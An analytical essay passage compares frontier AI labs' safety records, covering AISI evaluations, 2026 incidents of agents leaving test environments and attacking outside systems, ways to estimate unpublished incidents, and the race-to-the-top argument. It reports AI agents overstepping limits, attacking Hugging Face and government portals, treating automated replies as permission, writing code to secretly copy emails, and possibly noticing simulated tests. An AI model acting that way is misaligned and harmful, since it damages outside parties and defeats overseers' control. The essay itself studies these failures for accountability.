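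However, the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used, and AISI says most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity. These nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence about any one of them, since they averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still have about a 39% chance of completing nine runs without incident.

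The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and errors in some task descriptions led agents to believe they could not succeed without going outside the test. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack, but nobody had told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI is not sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Still, both labs' models worked under these conditions, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 episode its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

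Anthropic's model behaved worse than OpenAI's on this task, which suggests that the lab with the best scorecard does not always have the best-behaved model.

### One lab, two very different models

The evidence does not show that OpenAI's models are generally safer. In September, AISI reported on tests of three of them in a fully simulated environment. GPT-5.5 never completed an unauthorised attack on outside software, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra sometimes attacked even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

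The two newer models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving the less favourable outside findings out of its launch announcement. OpenAI did include them in the model's system card, which reports its tests and risks.

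| Test | Run by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond the authorised target | OpenAI | 0% | 48% |
| Serious flags on simulated internal tasks | OpenAI | About half as many as Sol | Twice as many as Astra |
| Completes an unauthorised attack in a simulation | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Breaks into a well-defended simulated network when told to | AISI | Every completed run | No runs |

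The last row suggests one reason for the disagreement. In December, AISI reported that Astra could break into a simulated company network that Sol never managed to enter (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). That test measured skill, because AISI had told the models to attack. But a model also needs skill to complete an unauthorised attack. Suppose two models each attempt an unauthorised attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeds in three-quarters of its attempts while the other succeeds in a sixth. Their completion rates would be 30% and about 7%, close to AISI's figures, even though they were equally willing to break the rules.

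Skill probably doesn't explain everything, since AISI also found that Astra took part in a range of unauthorised activities more often than the older models. Astra did better at asking for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But when an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

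Any of these models may also have noticed that the environment was simulated. This problem affects the labs' tests too, and OpenAI lists it among the limits of its results. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday tasks. According to the post, Sol was also "a lot worse" than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models at avoiding destructive actions while browsing or working on a computer. So Sol looks better than an Anthropic model in one setting and worse in another.

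On AISI's measure, Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack, although the same company made both. A comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore change with the choice of model. No one could have known from AISI's July results for Sol how Astra would behave in September.

### Incidents in 2026

The July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face is the most serious well-documented incident. It began when agents in an internal OpenAI security test left their test environment and reached the public internet. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. The complaint describes about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions, followed by two weeks of repair work for Hugging Face's security team, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

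In Anthropic's best-known case, Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during the company's own security tests. Help Net Security reports that this happened after a configuration error left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

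| Incident | Known harm | Time to detection | Who made it public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Compromised systems and two weeks of repair work | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the start | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its research safeguards |
| Claude models enter three organisations during Anthropic's tests, from April | Unauthorised access | Up to four months | Anthropic, in late July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations |
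| Mythos 5 and Sol act outside AISI's test, 25–28 July | AISI found no lasting harm | Up to three days | AISI, in early August | AISI restricted internet access and added live monitoring |

OpenAI's incident did more damage than the other two. Anthropic may have taken longer to find its breaches, though a small intrusion is easier to miss than an attack by hundreds of agents. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the alert, but it admits that the alert came from general security monitoring rather than a system built to watch the agents. Hugging Face publicly disclosed its breach before OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

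OpenAI has disclosed much more since then. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the company published six incidents in September, the first under a new disclosure policy. Later that month OpenAI said its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health statistics portal and opened non-public files. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

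Google's models can behave in similar ways. In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research institute, for confidential information. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that when the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one again. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently. Google did not run the experiment, so the episode is evidence about its model but not about how well Google supervises its own agents.

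Alibaba has had a case of agents acting without permission too, and the index's reviewers thought the company had dealt with it properly.

Counts of runaway agents leave out other kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have sued both OpenAI and Google over deaths they link to chatbots. The institute's reviewers cited incidents with sexualised companion chatbots at Meta and a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety. They also criticised Anthropic for a reported link between its technology and a US air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's limits because a human had made the final decision. If the link is real, this case involved far more deaths than any of the hacking incidents, although no Claude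 model had escaped anyone's control.

These cases are too different to combine into a score. For instance, Meta's record on child safety cannot show whether its agents would attack an outside company. A lab with weaker agents might also have fewer hacking incidents without being more careful.

### Counting incidents that nobody published

Even within one category, published counts can rank the labs in the wrong order. Suppose Lab A has 10 incidents, and detects and publishes eight of them. Lab B has 20 but detects only five, and publishes all five. The published counts would then show fewer incidents at Lab B, although it had twice as many.

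The labs may also use their agents to very different extents.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected and published | 80% | 25% |
| Published incidents | 8 | 5 |
| Hours of agent work | 1 million | 4 million |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 10 | 5 |

Lab B now has more incidents in total but half as many per hour of work. The total is a better measure of the danger Lab B poses to outsiders, while the rate is better for judging how its agents behave.

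The labs may have had far more incidents than have been published. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Many of these could turn out to be minor or false alarms. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

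Comparing California's 80 incidents with the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure would be unfair to OpenAI, because the two figures count different things and a state investigation helped to produce the first, while Anthropic chose to publish the second. OpenAI's published total will also keep growing. In October, Altman said the company would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). If a company's count rises after it adopts a disclosure policy, the company may only be reporting more.

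Four kinds of data would make a fair comparison possible:

- **A shared definition.** The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident, 700 misbehaving agents or 17,600 hostile actions. Labs would need to agree on the unit and on a scale of severity.
- **The amount of agent work.** Hours of work, broken down by type of task, would turn counts into rates. An agent that tests security has far more opportunity to attack someone than one that formats spreadsheets.
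- **The detection rate.** An outside evaluator could place 50 harmless staged incidents in a lab's logs without warning the monitoring team. If the team finds 40, it detects about 80% of incidents of that kind.
- **The publication rate.** The evaluator could then compare the lab's internal list with what it has told the public.

With these figures, an assessor can calculate each lab's total incidents by dividing the published count by the share of incidents that the lab detects and publishes. That gives 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 for Lab A and 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 for Lab B, so Lab B had more incidents although it published fewer.

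Staged incidents may be easier to find than real ones, so it helps to have a second way to estimate the total number of incidents. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. An evaluator can do the same with incidents. Suppose a lab's monitoring team finds 12 incidents in a set of logs, and an outside team searching the same logs separately finds 10, including six that the lab's team also found. The lab's team found 60% of the outside team's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6), although the two teams found only 16 between them. If both teams tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents, the true total is higher.

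Embedded evaluators such as the METR team at Anthropic might have enough access to try both methods. They would need permission to publish the detection rate even if it was embarrassing. Governments could also require labs to report how many hours their agents work, alongside the serious incidents that labs must already disclose under some laws.

### Does the order stay the same?

Anthropic leads all the scorecards, but it does not lead everywhere else.

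| Evidence | Anthropic compared with OpenAI | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecards | Ahead each time | They reward disclosure and share some of their evidence |
| Tests on each other's models, 2025 | Mixed | Each lab designed its own tests, and the models are now old |
| AISI's runs, July 2026 | Behind, for Mythos 5 against Sol | Few runs, which were not independent |
| Published hacking incidents, 2026 | Ahead, with less known harm | Unknown detection rates and amounts of agent work |

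Google DeepMind usually comes third on the scorecards, though AI Lab Watch put it second. The tests and incidents described here do not support ranking it. Meta and xAI do much worse than the three leaders on most measures of practice, but we have too little comparable evidence about their most capable agents to say whether those agents are more dangerous.

Part of the disagreement comes from disclosure. A lab that publishes more about itself tends to earn better grades on scorecards, but it also tends to have more incidents on its public record. The more open of two equally safe labs could therefore score higher despite having more recorded incidents. Disclosure cannot explain AISI's July result, though, because AISI observed the models itself.

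Anthropic has stronger documented practices than its rivals, and of the findings here, this is the most likely to hold up with better data. The evidence does not show that its models are more likely to stay within their instructions. Testing that would require running the labs' newest models on the same tasks, with the same safeguards on or off, far more times than AISI did in July. Reliably telling a model that misbehaves in 3% of runs from one that misbehaves in 6% takes about 750 runs of each. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in December. At that price, 750 runs would cost about $126,000 per model, which any frontier lab could easily afford.

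## Whether a careful lab lowers the total risk

Suppose someone paid for those 750 runs and found that one lab's models were clearly the best behaved. This would still not show that the lab makes the world safer, because the lab also affects what its rivals build and how fast they build it. People who want a careful lab at the frontier usually rely on three premises:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the careful lab does.
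- It is better for a careful developer to build it than a careless one.
- Working at the frontier gives a lab influence, research access and credibility that it would not have as an outsider.

### How firm the premises are

Amodei defends the idea that powerful AI is coming anyway by arguing that stopping its development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is further ahead of China than Amodei says, which would make that danger easier to manage. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he and the people who want a pause disagree mostly about whether one is possible.

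This premise also leaves out timing. Even if someone is bound to build powerful AI eventually, a new lab could bring the date forward by two years, leaving governments and safety researchers less time to prepare.

The premise about careful developers holds only if care makes a large difference. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe competent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If the technical problem is much harder than this belief assumes, careful and careless labs could fail in much the same way.

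Working at the frontier gives a lab a research advantage, because some safety experiments require retraining a capable model. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described one such experiment by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic. He was creating a version of Claude that secretly aimed to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, so that his team could check whether standard training removed the deception.

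But a researcher can sometimes get access to another company's model instead of founding a company to build one. Under a November 2026 agreement with OpenAI, the research organisation Apollo Research can examine some of OpenAI's unreleased models and training data for signs that the models covertly work against their developers, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. Six people will do this for four months. They have far less freedom than Hubinger did, but their work does not add another competitor.

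A leading lab can also show that a safeguard does not ruin a business, which gives it credibility that a research institute lacks. It is less clear how far ahead the lab has to be. After the White House accord on AI in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". According to thezvi, Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this comment better. In his November essay, Amodei writes that a lab that is behind can still push others to do better, though less powerfully.

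### The race to the top

Amodei calls this pull the "Race to the Top". A careful lab shows that responsible practices are possible, and market pressure then leads other companies to copy them. He stresses that the term does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once the lab publishes them. Good practices also attract talented people, so companies that want to hire those people have a reason to adopt similar practices. Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders supervise the whole industry.

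He gives the most detail on recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Amodei does not name the companies or practices in this account, so outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suggests that candidates may mention a practice because they think Anthropic's interviewers will approve, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

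Amodei also admits to "a real tension". A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. In October he told the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" when the company was at the frontier.

### A worked example

Whether the pull outweighs the acceleration depends mostly on what happens to the rivals. Suppose two labs are equally likely to reach AGI first, and whichever does has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 20%. If a careful lab with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe joins them, and all three are equally likely to be first, the total risk falls to the average of the three, about 17%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the last column, which drops the assumption that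 only the first AGI matters.

| Situation | Each rival's risk | Total if only the first AGI matters | Total if all the labs reach AGI and each can cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careful lab | 20% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| Careful lab joins, rivals carry on as before | 20% | 16.7% | 42.4% |
| Careful lab joins, rivals copy some of its practices | 17% | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Careful lab joins, rivals hurry | 25% | 20.0% | 49.4% |

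If only the first AGI matters, the careful lab helps even when nobody copies it, because it might build AGI before a riskier lab does. This benefit disappears once a faster race raises each rival's risk to 25%. A faster race could also make the careful lab less careful. If its own risk rose to 13% while each rival's rose to 25%, the total would be 21%, higher than if it had never joined.

The rivals' break-even risk depends on how likely the careful lab is to be first. If its chance were one in ten, the total risk would return to 20% once each rival's risk reached about 21%. A small lab can therefore do harm by alarming its competitors, even if it has little chance of preventing harm.

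In the last column, the careful lab adds its own risk without replacing anyone else's. It would have to bring each rival down to about 15.7% just to keep the total at 36%, so a reduction to 17% is not enough. The column about the first AGI applies if the winner can quickly protect everyone from later systems. If several labs reach AGI within months of one another and all of them use it, the last column is closer to the truth. Labs today are close together, so influence over rivals matters more to Anthropic's case than its chance of finishing first.

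### Which practices have spread

Safety frameworks are Anthropic's main example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks, including Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

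Anthropic published the first framework but did not invent the idea, which METR says it introduced in 2023. Governments were also pressing for such policies. Before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Most of the twelve companies published their frameworks only after the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Anthropic probably influenced what the later frameworks looked like more than whether companies wrote them.

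The spread of frameworks has also slowed. METR counted twelve in March 2025, and the number was the same that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, including Minimax and Inflection AI.

Companies can also copy the form of a framework without adopting its best parts. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Most companies have therefore not yet copied their rivals' best practices, and doing so could improve their frameworks a great deal.

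Frameworks may have had their largest effect through the law. Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's defence of the revised policy, argued that the case for such policies "heavily depends on them translating into regulation". Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one California passed. The legislators had their own reasons to act, but a working example made it easier for them to require what several companies were already doing.

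A lab's influence over the law does not always make the law stricter. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress, and the draft leaked in 2026. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better.

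OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic. Altman made it on the day Amodei published his own, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that it directly mirrored the first step of Amodei's plan. For weeks, the attack on Hugging Face had put OpenAI under pressure to accept more scrutiny, but Altman promised this measure only after Anthropic did.

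OpenAI's next step is weaker evidence that it was imitating Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the program fell far short of the promise. Apollo, for instance, cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the program as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI may therefore have made the promise because of Anthropic's example but taken the first steps to carry it out because of the accord.

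Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices includes practices that rivals have not copied. He says the company's filters against biological misuse block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors "sometimes sell against us" by advertising more permissive models. Anthropic says some companies have adopted similar filters, so there is market pressure both for and against them. Anthropic also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating from other countries. In October 2026, Amodei believed it was still the only frontier lab to do so.

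| Practice | What others did | Other likely causes | Anthropic's probable influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Eleven companies published their own | METR's proposal, government requests, the Seoul promise | Large on the format, smaller on the later adopters |
| Laws requiring frameworks | California, New York and the EU passed them | Legislators' own concerns about AI | Moderate, as an example and through lobbying |
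| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI made the same pledge, then started a narrower program | The Hugging Face attack, the White House accord | Large on the pledge, unclear on the program |
| Strict biological filters | Some labs added filters, while some rivals advertised looser ones | Rivals' own tests and frameworks | Mixed |
| No sales to Chinese-controlled companies | No frontier lab had followed by October 2026, according to Amodei | – | None visible |

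Practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a document, spread the furthest. Competitors have been slower to copy practices that turn away paying customers, though these would often reduce the danger most.

A race to the top does not require one lab to be the most careful at everything, because other labs can also start good practices. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI asked its rivals in November 2026 to follow it in publishing the perplexity of their models. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same. If Anthropic keeps that promise, its rivals can raise its standards too.

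### Whether safety-minded founders sped up the race

The acceleration objection begins with work that Anthropic's founders did before the company existed. Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of the seven founders also co-wrote a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which let researchers predict how much a model will improve as its size, data and computing power increase. These laws gave labs a reason to build larger models.

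According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued that OpenAI should make its language models larger as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The reasoning was that a long lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before others caught up. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

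Instead, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Researchers at Google and Meta then pressed their managers for the resources to build large models, and DeepMind put more effort into them. Amodei's plan had depended on OpenAI's willingness to wait, which he did not control. This history counts against any argument that a lab should advance quickly now so that it can be careful later.

Defenders have two reasonable answers. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, also wanted larger models, so OpenAI might have built GPT-3 without Amodei. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that slower progress would have let unused computing power accumulate, and that someone could later have used it to make a sudden, more disruptive jump. Hao's reporting weakens the first answer if it is extended to the whole industry. She concluded that no other company or investor was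 ready to spend on this scale before ChatGPT, which would mean that a few people at OpenAI changed the timing considerably.

The evidence about Anthropic itself is weaker. In October 2024, it became the first major lab to release a general model that could operate a computer's screen and keyboard, and OpenAI released a similar agent three months later. OpenAI probably could not have built its agent from nothing in that time, so both labs were likely already working on the idea. Anthropic's release may have led OpenAI to release its agent sooner, but the dates are not enough to establish this.

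Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include an in-house chip design team, $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower pace. They may well be ordinary for a frontier lab, but the acceleration objection is about the ordinary business of frontier labs, so his reply does not answer it.

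Anthropic does try to limit one way it could speed up its rivals. When METR reported in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, Anthropic removed details of what was driving the change. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He admitted that the details were also commercially sensitive and that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Even without the details, rivals now know that a speed-up of this size is possible.

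Anthropic replies more broadly that a lab which paused alone would only change who leads, because whoever continued "could inherit the lead", as Quartz (2026) reported in June. This is a good argument against one company halting abruptly, but it is less persuasive as a defence of pushing ahead, since a lab can keep pace with its rivals without trying to overtake them.

### Relaxed promises can spread too

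If rivals copy a leading lab's good practices, they may also copy it when it weakens its commitments, as Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Mowshowitz similarly asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. Rival labs could use the same justification, since every lab has competitors.

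Anthropic's retreats may lead other labs to weaken their frameworks, but this effect has not yet been established. OpenAI's competitor clause came before Anthropic's change, and the other labs' retreats have plausible causes of their own. It would be much better evidence if a rival weakened its framework soon after Anthropic's change and publicly referred to that change. Anthropic cannot consistently claim credit for the frameworks that followed its own while denying that its retreats could have any influence.

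### How safe the best practice is

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic's version of the top is "still woefully inadequate". He says Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that its rivals follow it in both races. Its influence then does more harm than good if the safety practices they copy would not prevent a catastrophe. He adds that a lab could race to the top from second place, where it would have less influence but would also push the field forward less.

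In the worked example, if both rivals copied the careful lab perfectly and nobody hurried, every lab would have a 10% risk of catastrophe. The world's risk would fall by half, but only to 10%, because imitation cannot make the industry safer than its safest lab.

Anthropic's policy partly supports the objection, because it recommends industry-wide measures that the company has not promised to adopt alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, thezvi reasons that if safety requires these measures, anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient. Anthropic answers that no single company could provide some of them. That explains why it falls short of its own standard, but it does not reduce the risk.

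Someone who thinks careful engineering can solve the problem should give the race to the top much more credit, because each good practice removes part of the danger and labs can keep improving their practices as they learn. But someone who expects current methods to fail on much more capable systems should care mainly about time, because the field would need years to find better methods. On that view, even a small acceleration in AI development could outweigh many shared safeguards.

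### What a small lead can buy

If a careful lab is three months ahead, it can hold back a dangerous model for about three months before someone else has one like it. The leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another, and Amodei wrote in November that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Many labs are also close behind. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier, and one in China.

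Anthropic's past delays show how quickly such a lead runs out. By Amodei's account, he held back an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Amodei said this delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead, but that it gave many companies time to secure their systems before everyone could use a model so skilled at hacking. A lead of a few months can therefore be valuable when defenders know what to fix and can fix it quickly, but it is far too short for solving a basic problem in alignment.

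If the labs coordinated, they could wait longer. A single American lab can slow down only by as much as it leads the next lab, but all of them together could use their lead over China, which is two to four times as long if "a few months" means three. Amodei's plan from September relies on such coordination. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that only its step on evaluators committed Anthropic to act alone. For competitors to agree on a pace, the US government would have to exempt them from antitrust law. In November, Amodei went further and argued that only legislation could make every lab comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

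If each 90-day wait shortened a lab's lead by 90 days, a lab three months ahead could wait once without falling behind, while a lab a year ahead could wait four times. With a year's lead, a lab could repeat a failed safety test, retrain the model and let outside researchers examine the result before a rival had anything similar. It could also show governments a dangerous capability while there was still time to write a law. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead would also start to matter.

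A long lead also makes the rivals' reactions less important. The table uses the earlier example, in which only the first AGI matters and the careful lab has a 10% risk.

| Careful lab's chance of being first | Total risk if rivals stay at 20% | Total risk if rivals rise to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| One in two | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Four in five | 12.0% | 13.0% |

If the lab also used its extra time to halve its own risk to 5%, the total in the bottom right corner would fall from 13% to 9%. But a lab that is far ahead may keep advancing instead of using the time to reduce risk, and a long lead would give the few people who run it great power. Rivals who fall far behind may also take larger risks to catch up, according to formal models of the race.

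The value of the year's lead depends on how the lab gained it. If its rivals slowed down or made mistakes, the extra time is a clear benefit. If the lab got ahead by building dangerous systems a year early, it would have to spend the whole year on safety just to release them when they would have appeared anyway. It would have gained a year of research on the real systems, but it would also have shown its rivals what was possible.

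The lab would also have to protect its weights from theft for the whole year, because a rival that stole the finished weights would catch up at once without having to copy any of the safeguards. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.
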